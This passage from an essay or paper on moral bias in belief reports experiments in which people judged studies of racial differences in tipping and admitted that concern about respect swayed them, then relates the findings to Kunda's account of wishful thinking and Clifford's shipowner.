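Participants also rated how much their judgement of the study was influenced by whether they thought it disrespectful to use race to form beliefs about people's tipping. For the study that found a difference, the average rating was 4.24 out of 7 among those who knew the results and 3.59 among those who did not. Across the whole experiment, 74 per cent said the influence was about right.

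In another experiment, with 700 people, 70 per cent believed the study that found no difference and 53 per cent believed the one that found a difference. People usually think they are less biased than others, but those who did not accept the finding of a difference thought concern about respect had affected them about as much as it had affected other participants.

These answers show that people will admit to a moral bias, but not that they noticed it affecting their judgement. The researchers had asked directly about respect and race, and someone who had just marked down a study of racial differences could have inferred that this concern was the reason. Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to make that inference whether or not it was true. Even so, a person who thought that only evidence should affect her judgement would have had reason to deny or at least regret the influence, and most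 participants did neither.

Kunda's account may still be right about most wishful thinking, since people seldom defend a belief by saying it is convenient. But when people think a bias is morally good, pointing it out may not persuade them to correct it. Clifford's shipowner dismissed his suspicions about the builders as ungenerous. If a friend had told him that his generosity towards the builders was biasing his judgement, he might have agreed and been proud of it, without noticing that it also saved him money.
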